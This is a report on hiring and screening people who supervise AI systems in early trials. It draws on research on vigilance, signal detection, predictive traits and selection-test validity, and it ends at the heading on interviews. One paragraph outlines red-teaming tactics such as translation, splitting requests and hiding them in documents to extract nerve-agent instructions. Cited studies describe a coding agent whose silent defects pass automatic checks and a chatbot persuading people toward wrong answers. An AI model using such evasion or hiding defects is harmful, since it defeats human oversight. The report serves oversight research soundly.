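# Recruiting and vetting the people who supervise AI systems in early trials

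## What these supervisors do and why they are hard to choose

Companies that build self-driving cars, delivery drones, content filters and language models usually begin with a trial deployment, which is limited early use of an immature system under human supervision. A supervisor here is anyone the operator pays to watch the system, correct it, stop it or probe it for faults during the trial. Safety drivers supervise test vehicles from the driver's seat. Visual observers and flight coordinators supervise drones, escalation reviewers supervise online content moderation, and red-teamers probe AI models that a developer has not yet released or is still changing.

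The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) warned that merely including a human is unlikely to prevent wrongful or harmful outcomes. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) cites cases in which operators caught a machine's errors and others in which they relied on its output and missed them. It also cites inconsistent gains from training. The difference in outcomes probably comes partly from the equipment and the organisation, and partly from the individual supervisor. An employer can't begin to separate these causes without a clear idea of what the supervisor is there to do.

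### What each job involves

Nuro, a self-driving company that tests in California, has advertised safety-driver shifts that run from 5:45 a.m. to 2:15 p.m., five days a week. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group, has published a routine for such shifts (AVSC, 2019). The crew starts with a briefing on software changes, known limitations and the day's route, then checks that the sensors are clean and firmly mounted. While the car drives itself, the driver may not use a phone, eat, or talk about anything except safe operation. The driver takes a 15-minute break about every two hours. Afterwards, the crew reports to the engineers and documents any unplanned intervention. The driver intervenes by braking, steering or accelerating, and from then on drives the car manually.

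When a company tests a delivery drone, a visual observer might stand at the edge of a field and watch the drone and the sky around it. If a helicopter comes in low, the observer, who has no controls, intervenes by warning the remote pilot over the radio. The proposed US rule for drones flown out of sight includes a flight coordinator, who oversees active flights from a display and can step in, for instance by ordering a drone home when a storm moves onto its route.

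An escalation reviewer works through a queue of cases passed up by software or front-line moderators. One might be a video of a beating that the software removed as graphic violence but the uploader calls evidence of police abuse. The reviewer reads the policy, looks at the context, and either upholds the removal or intervenes by restoring the video. In other cases, intervening means removing something that was left up.

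A red-teamer might have a week with an unreleased model to answer a single question, such as whether anyone can get it to give instructions for making a nerve agent. They try the request in another language, split into harmless-looking pieces, or hidden inside a document that they ask the model to summarise. Their intervention is the written finding, which includes steps that let an engineer reproduce the fault. It protects people only if it delays the release or leads to a repair.

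A radio call, a restored video and a bug report all count as interventions here, as does pressing the brake. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines intervention about as broadly. It includes correcting an output, halting a process, flagging a case, escalating a decision, and retraining or redesigning the system. It also separates real-time oversight, which stops a single bad output before it does harm, from systemic oversight, which changes the system so that later outputs improve. Drivers, observers and coordinators do real-time oversight, while red-teamers do systemic oversight. Reviewers correct single decisions, often after a post has gone up, but engineers can also learn from a run of similar reversals that the software needs changing.

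### Noticing, judging and acting

Gaube and colleagues describe oversight as a loop of monitoring, assessing risk, deciding and intervening. For hiring, this can be reduced to three steps. A supervisor has to notice that something may be wrong, judge whether it warrants intervention, and act. Someone can be good at two of these steps and fail at the third, and each job depends on some steps much more than others.

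For a safety driver, most of the difficulty is in noticing the problem. Once the car is clearly not slowing for a pedestrian, the driver has little left to judge, but may have only a second or two to act. Noticing is an even larger part of a visual observer's work, because the observer only has to say one sentence to the remote pilot, who does the rest. Flight coordinators probably need to use more judgment, since a display of several flights will show many small irregularities that need no response.

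Software and front-line staff do most of the noticing before a case reaches an escalation reviewer, so the reviewer's job is almost entirely judging. Even an excellent reviewer cannot catch a post that nobody flagged. For red-teamers, the hard part is again noticing problems, but they have to cause a failure before they can notice it.

A competent supervisor can notice a problem and judge it correctly but still fail to act. Gaube and colleagues count authority, skill and willingness among the things that make a supervisor able to intervene. For example, a reviewer may see that a removal was wrong but let it stand because reversals annoy the team lead.

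Drivers and observers wait for rare failures, reviewers decide a stream of hard cases, and red-teamers look for ways to make the system fail. One set of traits is unlikely to suit all of this work. Someone who can't resist interfering with a system that is running normally would be dangerous in a moving test car but close to ideal as a red-teamer. A driver has to tolerate hours in which nothing goes wrong. A reviewer rarely gets such an hour, and has to judge the five-hundredth case by the same standard as the fifth, often while viewing distressing material. These conclusions are inferred from the tasks, and measured correlations between traits and performance could still contradict them. Some qualities plausibly matter in every role, most obviously a willingness to overrule a system that the employer is proud of.

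### Misses and false alarms

A miss is a failure to intervene when needed, and a false alarm is an unneeded intervention. Employers understandably tend to care about misses, but a count of misses alone is a poor measure of how well someone supervises.

Signal detection theory explains why. It places the evidence of trouble on a scale from faint to overwhelming. Harmless moments cluster towards the faint end and real faults towards the other, but the two clusters overlap. *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) defines sensitivity as the distance between the averages of the clusters, which measures how well a person can tell faults from harmless moments. The response criterion is the point on the scale at which the person decides the evidence is strong enough to intervene.

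Take three invented safety drivers, each of whom meets 20 real faults and 1,000 moments that look odd but are harmless:

| Driver | Faults caught | Misses | False alarms | Harmless moments left alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16 | 4 | 50 | 950 |
| B | 11 | 9 | 10 | 990 |
| C | 11 | 9 | 50 | 950 |

A manager who counts only misses will think B and C equally bad. Sensitivity, usually written d′, is the share of faults caught minus the share of harmless moments that set off an intervention, with both shares first converted into standard deviations on a bell curve. It is about 2.5 for A and B, and about 1.8 for C. B can tell a fault from a harmless moment as well as A can, but waits for stronger evidence before intervening. C takes over needlessly as often as A does and misses more than twice as many faults. B may need only a clearer instruction, or a manager who doesn't complain about interrupted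 tests, because rewards and penalties affect how much evidence a supervisor waits for (the criterion). C needs training, a better display or a different job.

Researchers have only recently begun to apply this framework to people who oversee AI. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues for doing so using the example of two imaginary forensic analysts. Both trust their AI tools, which affect how they weigh evidence and therefore which mistakes they make.

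A real trial seldom yields numbers as good as those in the table. Skinner and Giesbrecht point out that when false alarms start close to zero, they have no room to fall, so nobody can distinguish a loss of sensitivity from a more cautious criterion. A safety driver who meets two faults in a month gives the employer almost nothing to calculate from. Red-teamers are even harder to assess, because their misses stay unknown until somebody else finds the fault.

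### What watching does to people

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) described the underlying problem in industrial plants. She observed that automation leaves people to monitor the automatic system and to take over or call for help when it goes wrong, but also makes them worse at both tasks. Manual skill fades without use, so an experienced operator who has spent months monitoring may be an inexperienced one when they have to take over, which is also when the process is likely to need unusual handling.

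Supervisors also lose context. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might arrive a quarter to half an hour early to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over in a hurry has no time to build this working picture of the system and its surroundings, which psychologists call situation awareness. Somon, Campagne and colleagues (2017), in *Performance Monitoring Applied to System Supervision*, group its loss with complacency and falling vigilance as the "out-of-the-loop" phenomenon. The three often occur together, but they are different failings, and an employer who confuses them will pick the wrong remedy.

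People get worse at detecting rare signals the longer they keep watch, an effect called the vigilance decrement. In 1943 the British commissioned Norman Mackworth to find out why airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. He had people watch a clock hand for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) recounts that detection dropped steeply in the first 30 minutes and more slowly after that. A review, *Vigilance Decrement and Enhancement Techniques*, cites a 15% fall within 30 minutes on a monotonous task.

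Bainbridge concluded from such studies that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. That limit probably applies only in part to safety drivers. If it applied fully, AVSC's baseline of a break every two hours would be indefensible. Hemmerich and colleagues distinguish driving on a long, empty highway, which calls for vigilance in the strict sense, from driving in rush-hour traffic, which calls for constant attention to a busy scene. A test car in a city gives its driver plenty to look at even when the car's own faults are rare. Still, AVSC concedes that there is no definitive research on shift limits for these drivers, and it takes its examples from pilots, truckers and railway crews, whose work is mostly not waiting for a machine to fail.

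What exactly declines is also less clear than the curve suggests. Hemmerich and colleagues report one study that linked the decrement to a more cautious criterion, lower sensitivity and more lapses of attention. In later studies with the same method, only the criterion and the lapses were robust predictors. If this holds up, people late in a watch can mostly still recognise a fault, but they want more evidence before they report it, or their attention has lapsed when it appears. Selecting candidates for sharp perception would then leave much of the problem unsolved.

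Somon, Campagne and colleagues (2022), in *Brain mechanisms of automated conflict avoidance simulator supervision*, cite evidence that people's minds wander more often after only 20 minutes of supervising an automated system. Their own experiment also shows how different a laboratory task can be from the job. Eighteen people judged whether a simulated aircraft had chosen the right way round an obstacle. The simulator chose wrongly 40% of the time, because the researchers needed enough errors for their brain recordings, and it froze until each person answered. A safety driver sees errors far less often and has to respond while the car is moving.

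Automation complacency is reduced checking of a system because it has usually worked. It can build up over weeks, and a night's sleep does not cure it. Checking less is a sensible response to a machine that seldom fails, rather than plain laziness, and on most days it does no harm. But a single lapse can be fatal. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was looking away from the road. Forcing people to look busy does not help much because, as Bainbridge remarked, operators told to keep a log can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

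Complacency takes different forms in the other jobs. An escalation reviewer may come to accept whatever verdict the software proposes. A red-teamer may decide after forty failed attempts that the model is sound and stop testing.

### Why an immature system makes it harder

With a mature system, an employer can list the common failures, train people on them and test candidates against them. In a trial deployment, that list does not exist yet. Bainbridge pointed out that unknown faults cannot be simulated, and concluded that training has to teach general strategies instead of specific responses. Hiring tests are limited in the same way. An employer can test how candidates handle the failures that engineers have thought of, but has to hope that the results predict how they will handle the rest.

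The system also keeps changing while people are supervising it. AVSC wants crews to hear about software updates at least daily, and before every trip if updates come that often. Experience with the system becomes outdated unusually fast, and a driver who learned last week that the car hesitates at left turns may be wrong about it today. Similarly, retraining a classifier changes the mix of cases that reviewers see, and red-teamers may find that an attack that worked on one version of a model fails on the next, while an older attack starts working again.

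Supervision also gets harder as the system improves. Suppose a safety driver covers 120 miles a shift. If the car needs rescuing once every 10 miles, the driver intervenes a dozen times a shift, which helps them stay alert. At one rescue per 1,000 miles, the driver intervenes about once in eight shifts, and at one per 10,000 miles, once in roughly four months of full-time work. AVSC also notes that drivers have to stay vigilant for longer stretches as failures become rarer.

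The trial need not grow more dangerous, since a thousandfold drop in failures outweighs a good deal of inattention. But a driver hired to handle a prototype that failed often is by then doing a different job, with less practice and less reason to expect trouble, and the company has almost no recent interventions by which to judge the driver's work. Bainbridge thought the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in operator training, which is the opposite of how most companies would budget.

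*Uber, Nuro and Lucid Pull the Safety Driver From Their Bay Area Robotaxis* (Faisal, 2026) reported that Nuro had tested its Lucid robotaxis around the clock since December 2025 with a safety operator in the driver's seat. In November 2026, Nuro began running them in four Bay Area cities with nobody behind the wheel. Presumably the operators' last weeks were their quietest, and a failure then would have surprised them most.

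### The order of hiring decisions

An employer may not discover an early hiring mistake until a supervisor misses a fault, so the order of the decisions matters. The employer should first define which failures the supervisor will be able to see, how much time they will have, and what they may do about them. It needs that definition to decide which traits to look for, and it needs to know the traits before it buys a screening test. Pay, hours and the authority to stop the system come next, because they affect how readily people intervene, whatever their traits. The employer should settle who is liable for a miss before the trial begins, while candidates can still turn the terms down. Checking supervisors on the job comes last and has to continue throughout the trial, since the task will probably have changed by the third month.

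## Which traits predict who notices and intervenes

In most research on supervisors' traits, psychologists give volunteers a set of tests, then have them watch a machine, drive a simulator or search a screen, and check whether people with higher scores catch more faults. They usually report the result as a correlation, a number from −1 to 1, where 0 means the test doesn't help predict performance and either extreme means it predicts performance perfectly. Real correlations are modest. General mental ability is among the best predictors of performance across all kinds of jobs, with correlations of about .40 and above, and how useful even that is to an employer depends on how many candidates there are to choose from.

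### Working with automation

The US Air Force expects its recruits to spend more time supervising autonomous systems, and wanted to know what to test them for. In *An Investigation of Aptitude Requirements for Human Operators in Human-Automation Interaction*, Brady, Shermadou and colleagues (2020) pooled existing studies in a meta-analysis. They searched research databases and reference lists, and asked other researchers for correlations missing from their papers. Each study had to measure both a trait and an outcome of interest. The main analysis included only studies in which participants worked with automation, so it excluded those in which they steered a drone by remote control with no automated help. The team averaged the correlations, giving larger samples more weight and assuming that the true correlation varies from study to study.

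Spatial ability, the skill of mentally rotating shapes, had the strongest link with performance, at .52. One common test is to judge whether two drawings could show the same cube. In much of the research on spatial ability, people search for targets or edit routes on a screen, so the figure probably applies better to a flight coordinator's job than to an escalation reviewer's. Working memory, the capacity to hold information in mind while using it, had the next strongest link, at .43.

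The team also pooled studies of two component tasks, monitoring and multitasking, whether or not they involved automation. Fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, did best on both, at .40 for monitoring and .42 for multitasking. The team found no studies of fluid intelligence in people working with automation itself. For four other traits, the three sets of results can be compared directly:

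| Trait | Working with automation | Monitoring | Multitasking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working memory | .43 | .31 | .27 |
| Attentional control (self-rated) | .33 | .28 | .16 |
| Conscientiousness | .26 | .19 | −.07 |
| Neuroticism | −.17 | −.15 | −.16 |

Conscientious people, those who are careful and self-disciplined, did better with automation on average. But the 95% confidence interval runs from .08 to .42, so the trait could be nearly useless or about as good a predictor as working memory. At multitasking, conscientious people did very slightly worse, and the direction was the same in every study. Brady and colleagues suspect that they want to check the details themselves, which hurts their performance when there is too much to check. They cite an experiment in which, under heavy workload, more conscientious people relied less on the automation, were less accurate and missed more tasks.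 This probably matters more when hiring a coordinator for a dozen drones than when hiring a safety driver, who watches one car.

People high in neuroticism, a tendency to anxiety and other negative emotions, did slightly worse everywhere. Extraverts did slightly worse at monitoring (−.15). With automation, the average effect of extraversion was near zero, but the interval (−.44 to .36) is wide enough that the effect could be moderate in either direction. Agreeable people did slightly better with automation (.15), probably because they trust it more. That trust helps when the system is reliable but could be a drawback in a trial deployment.

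Coping style correlated more strongly with monitoring performance. People who handle stress by concentrating on the task did better (.34), and people who try to ignore the problem did worse (−.33). These correlations are large for questionnaires, but people often fill in such questionnaires about a task they have just finished, and someone who has just done badly may well report having given up.

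The text of the meta-analysis reports a correlation of +.31 between boredom proneness and performance, which taken literally means that people who bore easily make better supervisors. But Brady and colleagues attribute the correlation to the trait's association with vigilance, and elsewhere cite research linking the trait to failures of sustained attention, so their explanation only makes sense if the correlation is negative. The plus sign may be a typo, or the team may have reversed the scale. Only the underlying studies could show which, and until somebody checks them, employers shouldn't select on this trait in either direction.

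People who play more video games also did better with automation (.30). This doesn't show that playing games makes people better supervisors. Brady and colleagues criticise the best-known study supporting that idea for comparing heavy players with people who had never played, and cite a later meta-analysis that found no evidence that games improve cognitive ability. Gamers may do better because they find supervisory tasks less stressful. Researchers have no agreed way to measure gaming experience, and usually ask how often and how long people have played recently.

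### Taking over a car

Schnebelen, Mars and colleagues (2025), in *Highly automated driving*, recruited 118 licensed drivers aged 20 to 60 and analysed data from 113. Each driver took nine cognitive and visual tests and faced one emergency in a simulator. The car drove itself at 110 km/h behind another vehicle while the driver read scrolling text on a side screen for about six minutes. The text stopped, and two seconds later the vehicle ahead changed lanes to reveal a stationary car. An alert sounded, and the driver had eight seconds before impact. Two faster cars were approaching in the only free lane, and the nearer one entered the blind spot after three seconds. Sixty-three of the 113 drivers avoided a collision.

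The researchers used the test scores, age and driving experience to build a statistical model, which classified 70.79% of the 113 drivers correctly. Guessing that every driver would succeed would have been right 55.8% of the time, so the model classified only 17 more drivers correctly than that guess. It also identified only 30 of the 50 who crashed. Still, among the 70 drivers it passed, 29% crashed, compared with 44% of the whole group, which would be a worthwhile improvement if it held up with new drivers.

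The model would probably predict less accurately in a new group of drivers. The researchers chose it from all 32,767 possible combinations of 15 measures, and the best of so many will fit well partly by luck. They then shuffled its five predictors 10,000 times, and no shuffled version did as well. But they shuffled only the five measures already selected and didn't repeat the search, so the check doesn't measure how much luck the search contributed. Taken one at a time, only two of the 15 measures separated the drivers who crashed from those who didn't, and neither difference survives a correction for the number of comparisons.

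Spatial working memory was the strongest of the five predictors. In the test for it, people watch squares light up on a grid and repeat the sequence. Two extra levels, about one standard deviation, raised the odds of success by roughly 56%. Skill at following a moving ball with a mouse raised them by about 42% per standard deviation, and annual mileage by about 24%.

The other two predictors measured inhibitory control, the ability to cancel a response or ignore a distraction, and people who were better at it crashed more. (A sentence in the paper's conclusion states the reverse, but the rest of the paper is consistent.) Schnebelen and colleagues suggest that these drivers ignored the road so well while reading that they were slow to return their attention to it. If so, the finding has little bearing on safety drivers, who aren't allowed to read. Rejecting a self-controlled candidate because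 of it would be a mistake.

An earlier experiment that Schnebelen and colleagues review is closer to the job because some of its drivers had no other task during automated driving. Those with better working memory steered more steadily after taking over, but inhibitory control made no difference. These are only two experiments, but they agree with each other and with the Air Force meta-analysis on working memory.

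The same review covers facts an employer can get from an application form. Age explains only a small part of how well people take over, and studies of gender contradict each other. Experienced drivers consistently take over better than novices, but no faster. In the new experiment, only annual mileage helped, while age and years since passing the driving test did not. A candidate who has held a licence for 20 years but rarely drives may therefore be a worse choice than someone who has driven for a living for three years.

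Every driver in the simulator got an alert when it was time to take over. A safety driver often gets no alert and has to notice a mistake the car has not detected. The experiment therefore mostly tested how well people judge and act after an alert, and gives little idea of who would notice a mistake without one.

Working memory also seems to matter more when failures come one after another. In *Reaction Times to Consecutive Automation Failures*, 85 people monitored automated aircraft functions. They reacted more slowly to a second failure than to the first, a delay psychologists call cognitive lock-up. People with better working memory and sustained attention had a small advantage on the first failure and a larger one on the second. This is most relevant to flight coordinators, since a storm that endangers one drone may well endanger several.

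### Finding rare targets

A visual observer scanning the sky for a helicopter is doing what psychologists call low-prevalence search, where the target is usually absent. Peltier and Becker (2017), in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, analysed results from 141 undergraduates who looked for a letter T among offset L shapes. The students found 58% of the Ts when half of the displays contained one and 40% when only a tenth did. When Ts were rarer, they also gave up sooner on the displays without one.

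Five measures, which took about an hour to test, together explained about 52% of the differences between students in rare-target accuracy: performance on the same search with common targets, visual working memory, vigilance, speed at shifting attention, and introversion. Most of this came from the search with common targets, which had a standardised weight of .60, compared with .13 to .15 for each of the others, and would explain about 45% on its own. The study is therefore weak evidence for screening on personality or memory, but much better evidence for testing candidates on a version of the job in which faults are frequent. Such a test would also spare employers from running thousands of uneventful trials to find out who spots rare targets.

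Peltier and Becker argue that their measures identify people who are better at telling targets from distractors, because high scorers did not raise more false alarms. But the students made only about one false alarm each in 243 target-free displays, so Skinner and Giesbrecht's warning about false alarms that start close to zero applies here.

The link with persistence is clearer. Students who searched longer before declaring a display empty were much more accurate with rare targets (a correlation of .79). This should carry over best to jobs where people control their own pace. A red-teamer can spend another hour on an attack, and a reviewer can rewatch a video if the quota allows, but a safety driver can't take longer to look at the road.

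*Individual differences in visual search* (Wagner, Zurlo and Rusconi, 2024) reviews many more search experiments and finds that performance is consistently linked to visual processing ability and conscientiousness, among other traits. In one of these experiments, conscientious people missed fewer targets even though all the participants were trained searchers. Peltier and Becker, who gave their students a 20-question personality test, found no such link.

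Wagner and colleagues also point to a weakness across the field. Psychologists designed many of these tasks to study what people have in common, and often nobody knows whether a person who scores well today will score well next week. Unreliable scores can't predict much, which may explain some of the weak correlations.

### Faults that nobody expects

In all the experiments so far, people knew roughly what they were looking for. A trial deployment also produces failures that nobody anticipated. The closest laboratory equivalent to missing one of these is inattentional blindness, in which people concentrating on one thing fail to see something else in plain view.

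Kreitz, Furley and colleagues (2015), in *Inattentional Blindness and Individual Differences in Cognitive Abilities*, asked people to judge which arm of a briefly flashed cross was longer. After many trials, a grey square appeared beside the cross without warning. Of the 116 people analysed, 47% noticed it when it was near the centre and 29% when it was further away. The researchers also measured working memory, breadth of attention, resistance to distraction and everyday absent-mindedness. Working memory and breadth of attention together explained about 1% of the variation in who noticed the distant square. They explained about 12% for the near one, but none of the individual correlations would remain significant after correction for multiple tests.

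In a second study of 198 people, the team added a task with moving shapes. Working memory weakly predicted noticing in one of the four conditions, and no cognitive measure predicted it in the other three. People who noticed the unexpected object in one task were only slightly more likely to notice it in the other. Kreitz and colleagues conclude that noticing the unexpected depends mostly on chance for everyone and is hardly a stable trait. If they are right, an interviewer who stages a single surprise would learn very little about the candidate.

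Later findings are mostly similar. *Individual differences in inattentional blindness* (2024) pooled 74 samples, analyzed 14 cognitive and 19 personality measures separately, and found little sign that any of them predicted noticing. Many of those analyses included few people, so they could have missed modest effects. Frischkorn (2024), in *Are individual difference in inattentional blindness related to cognitive abilities*, describes a large preregistered test that should give a firmer answer.

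Expectation made far more difference than ability. After the square first appeared unexpectedly, Kreitz and colleagues asked participants whether they had seen anything besides the cross. When the square appeared again a few trials later, 77% noticed it near the centre and 57% further out, a gain of about 30 percentage points from knowing that something might appear. Supervisors in a trial are somewhere between these two situations, since they know that the system will fail but often not how. Telling them what the latest software update might break could easily improve detection more than selecting people by memory scores.

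### Errors in an AI model's output

Reviewers and red-teamers spend much of their time reading, and have to decide whether something that looks plausible is wrong. In experiments that test this kind of judgment, knowledge of the subject most consistently predicts who notices the errors.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people supervise a coding agent. Some of its programs contained silent defects, which broke a requirement but still passed the automatic checks. Beginners in the programming language caught and resolved 17% of these, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. This trend is unsurprising, but there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so their percentages represent about two of 12 defects and eight of 14, respectively. How often people used AI agents made no detectable difference. This matters for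 hiring because applicants can easily list heavy use of AI tools on a CV, and recruiters can easily mistake it for skill at checking the tools' work.

Whether someone caught a defect depended at least as much on the defect as on the person. People caught 75% of the silent defects in the easiest task and 8% in the hardest. A candidate's confidence is a bad guide to what they have overlooked, since in 79% of the cases where people missed a defect, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five.

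Studies of professional radiologists show a similar pattern. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestions were right, the least and most experienced readers rated about 80% and 82% of the images correctly. When the suggestions were wrong, the least experienced rated 20% correctly, the moderately experienced 25% and the most experienced 46%. Experience helped considerably, but even the most experienced readers got more than half of these images wrong. The three groups would have looked almost the same on images with correct suggestions, so an employer can see the difference only by testing people on cases the system gets wrong. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* found that incorrect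 AI feedback lowered the accuracy of people interpreting X-ray images by 4.8 percentage points overall and by 9.6 points among students.

Hiring people who distrust AI may not improve error detection, because low trust is probably more a result of catching mistakes than a cause of it. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people who put more trust in a model's reasoning found fewer of its errors. However, the experiment asked about trust in the same trials in which people looked for errors, and someone who has missed an error has no reason to lose trust. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) measured trust beforehand, along with people's familiarity with and use of generative AI, and found that none of these predicted how accurately they spotted errors.

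Evidence on thinking style is contradictory. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people discuss reasoning questions with a chatbot that argued for an assigned answer. People high in need for cognition (roughly, enjoyment of hard thinking) were the best at resisting persuasion. In the experiment on forcing functions, or prompts that make users stop and think, people who scored higher on actively open-minded thinking were less accurate at spotting errors. The two scales measure different things, and willingness to revise one's views may well be a drawback when the argument for revising them is fluent but false. Still, an employer who wants "critical thinkers" would have trouble justifying a choice between the questionnaires.

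In the chatbot experiments, a chatbot that had been wrong every time still persuaded people 48% of the time if nobody told them the correct answers, compared with 21% if they were told after each conversation. An escalation reviewer who never hears which decisions were mistaken is in much the same position as the people without feedback, even if the employer chose that reviewer well.

### From the laboratory to the job

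*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticizes research on overseeing AI for relying mostly on artificial checking tasks and indirect measures of success. The paper is about software developers, but the criticism applies to all four jobs here. The flaws in this evidence don't all skew the findings in the same direction.

Many of the participants were students. They resemble each other in age and education, and probably differ less in ability than job applicants would, which tends to make correlations too small. But students who take part for course credit have little reason to try hard. If the same people make little effort on both the memory test and the search task, the two scores will correlate even if memory has nothing to do with searching. Nearly all applicants who want the job will make an effort on the test, so this part of the correlation will disappear.

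The sessions were also short. The drivers in the takeover experiment had about seven minutes of automation before the emergency, whereas a safety driver works for hours at a stretch and may watch the same car for months. Brady and colleagues note that most experiments are too short to produce real boredom, and they couldn't find enough comparable studies to pool results on complacency. This gap is serious because the people who are most attentive on their first day may not be the ones still checking in week ten.

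Faults were far too common in both experiments. Even the "rare" targets in the search experiment appeared in a tenth of the displays, and the coding agent produced faulty work in two tasks out of three. Peltier and Becker think their predictors might become stronger as targets become rarer, but acknowledge that training could matter much more. In the coding experiment, people caught half of the silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only one in eleven when a single correct task came in between. This comparison rests on 35 tasks, but if it is roughly right, alertness can fade after one success, and whether someone notices a fault could depend on what happened in the past hour as well as on traits measured at the interview.

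Many of the automation studies measured personality with very short questionnaires, such as one with ten questions, and didn't report how reliable they were. Brady and colleagues conclude that personality probably matters more than their figures suggest, and that much of the existing work is a poor guide to its real role. This is a reason to do better research, but employers still shouldn't rely on personality tests, because applicants, unlike study volunteers, have an obvious reason to hide being careless or anxious.

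The largest omission in these experiments is willingness to act. Participants risked nothing by intervening, since they couldn't delay a test schedule or displease a manager. The experiments can show who notices a fault and who responds well to it, but not who would stop a demonstration in front of investors. The closest substitute they measure is resistance to a persuasive chatbot, which is a weak proxy.

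The trait ratings in the table below reflect these doubts. The last column is inferred, since none of these studies measured people doing any of the four jobs.

| Trait | Strength of evidence | Jobs to which it plausibly transfers |
|---|---|---|
| Working memory | Moderate to good: similar results for automation, takeover and repeated failures, but little help with unexpected events | Flight coordinator, safety driver |
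| Spatial ability | Moderate: high pooled correlation, mostly relevant to visual tasks | Flight coordinator, safety driver |
| Fluid intelligence | Moderate for monitoring and multitasking, untested with automation | Flight coordinator; reviewer and red-teamer by analogy |
| Skill at the same task with frequent faults | Strong in one study of students | Visual observer; perhaps all four jobs |
| Knowledge of the subject | Moderate: same direction in programming and radiology, but small groups | Red-teamer, escalation reviewer |
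| Recent driving experience | Moderate: better takeovers, but not faster ones | Safety driver |
| Conscientiousness | Weak to moderate for monitoring and search, slightly negative for multitasking | Safety driver, visual observer |
| Low neuroticism | Weak but consistent | Safety driver, flight coordinator; untested with distressing material |
| Task-focused coping | Moderate correlation, but self-reported | Safety driver, visual observer |
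| Introversion | Weak | Visual observer, if any |
| Video-game experience | Moderate correlation, unclear cause, no agreed measure | Flight coordinator, as a tie-breaker at most |
| Need for cognition, open-minded thinking | Contradictory | Possibly red-teamer, but not yet usable |
| Weak inhibitory control | One study, probably specific to drivers who were reading | None |
| Boredom proneness | Direction unclear | None until somebody settles the direction |
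| Trust in AI, or frequent use of it | No link when measured beforehand | None |
| Age and gender | Little or inconsistent effect | None |

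## Screening candidates: tests, work samples and background checks

To find people with the right traits among several hundred applicants, employers usually start with a task analysis and a list of minimum requirements, then give a cognitive test, a structured interview and a work sample. After that they check records, make a conditional offer and, where the law allows, send the candidate for a medical examination. They put cheap steps early so that few people reach the expensive ones, and put the medical last mainly for legal reasons.

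A task analysis is a written account of what the supervisor must do. The employer compiles it by watching and questioning people who already do the work. For a flight coordinator, one entry might be to notice within 20 seconds that a drone has stopped reporting its position and order nearby drones to hold. The employer bases the interview questions and the work sample on these entries, which also help it defend its tests if a rejected applicant sues. It should revise the analysis after every major change to the system.

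Minimum requirements, such as a driving licence or fluency in the language of the posts under review, exclude people who plainly can't do the job, but they don't help recruiters choose among the rest.

### How well each method predicts performance

A method's validity coefficient is the correlation between candidates' scores and their later job performance. For two decades, employers relied on a 1998 summary by the psychologists Frank Schmidt and John Hunter. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) concluded in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* that many of the 1998 figures were too high. The table shows the 1998 and 2022 figures, with updates from *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023).

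| Method | 1998 validity | Revised validity | Low-end validity (10th percentile) | White–Black score gap, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | .51 | .42 | .18 | .23 |
| Job knowledge test | .48 | .40 | .23 | .54 |
| Work sample | .54 | .33 | .21 | .67 |
| Cognitive ability test | .51 | .31 (.23 in newer studies) | .13 | .79 |
| Integrity test | .41 | .31 | .05 | .10 |
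| Conscientiousness questionnaire | .31 | .21 | .02 | −.07 |
| Unstructured interview | .38 | .19 | −.01 | .32 |
| Years of experience | .18 | .07 | −.07 | .49 |

The figures fell largely because researchers had been adjusting them upwards by too much. People who already have a job differ less in ability than the people who applied for it, which makes any correlation among them look smaller, so researchers adjust it upwards. But they took the size of the adjustment from studies in which the employer had used the test to hire, which can narrow the range of ability a lot, and applied it to every study. About 80% of the studies tested existing employees hired in some other way, and in those studies the range is usually only slightly narrower.

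Critics reply that employees' scores vary less than those of the general workforce, so leaving out the correction makes cognitive tests look worse than they are. Sackett, Berry and colleagues answer in *A reply to commentaries on “Revisiting the design of selection systems”* that this evidence comes from the older half of a US government dataset. In the newer half, which covers about 38,000 people, they estimate that applicants' scores were only 6% more spread out than employees'. Steel and Fariborzi (2024), in *A Longitudinal Meta-Analysis of Range Restriction Estimates*, also trace overestimates to using national norms instead of recent local applicants. The critics still disagree, and several of them joined Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues (2025) in writing *In defence of cognitive ability testing*.

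Newer data support the lower figures. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability*, a meta-analysis of 153 samples of 40,740 people in total, all from this century, estimates the validity of cognitive tests at .22. The common claim that general mental ability predicts performance at .40 or more is therefore unreliable, at least when managers rate the performance.

Cucina and Hayes (2023), in *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring*, reanalysed older studies and found that cognitive ability correlated at .27 with managers' ratings but at .49 with hands-on tests, in which workers carry out tasks in front of an examiner. Sackett and colleagues accept that their conclusions apply only to ratings. They also distinguish maximum performance, which people reach when watched for a short time, from typical performance over months. A cognitive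 test may well identify candidates who could handle a sudden failure, but be much less useful for finding those who will still be watching the road in the third hour of a shift.

Another reason to use the cognitive test in a trial deployment is that supervisors have to keep relearning a system that changes every week. Sackett and colleagues regard the test as the best available predictor of how well people learn in training, although nobody has yet rechecked the training figures for the same statistical error. But an employer that already uses several good methods gains little by adding the test. In a simulated combination of six methods, leaving it out lowered the overall validity only from .61 to .56. It is probably sensible to give the test modest weight for flight coordinators, whose work depends heavily on memory and spatial ability, and to skip it where a work sample already covers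 the same skills.

### Interviews and work samples

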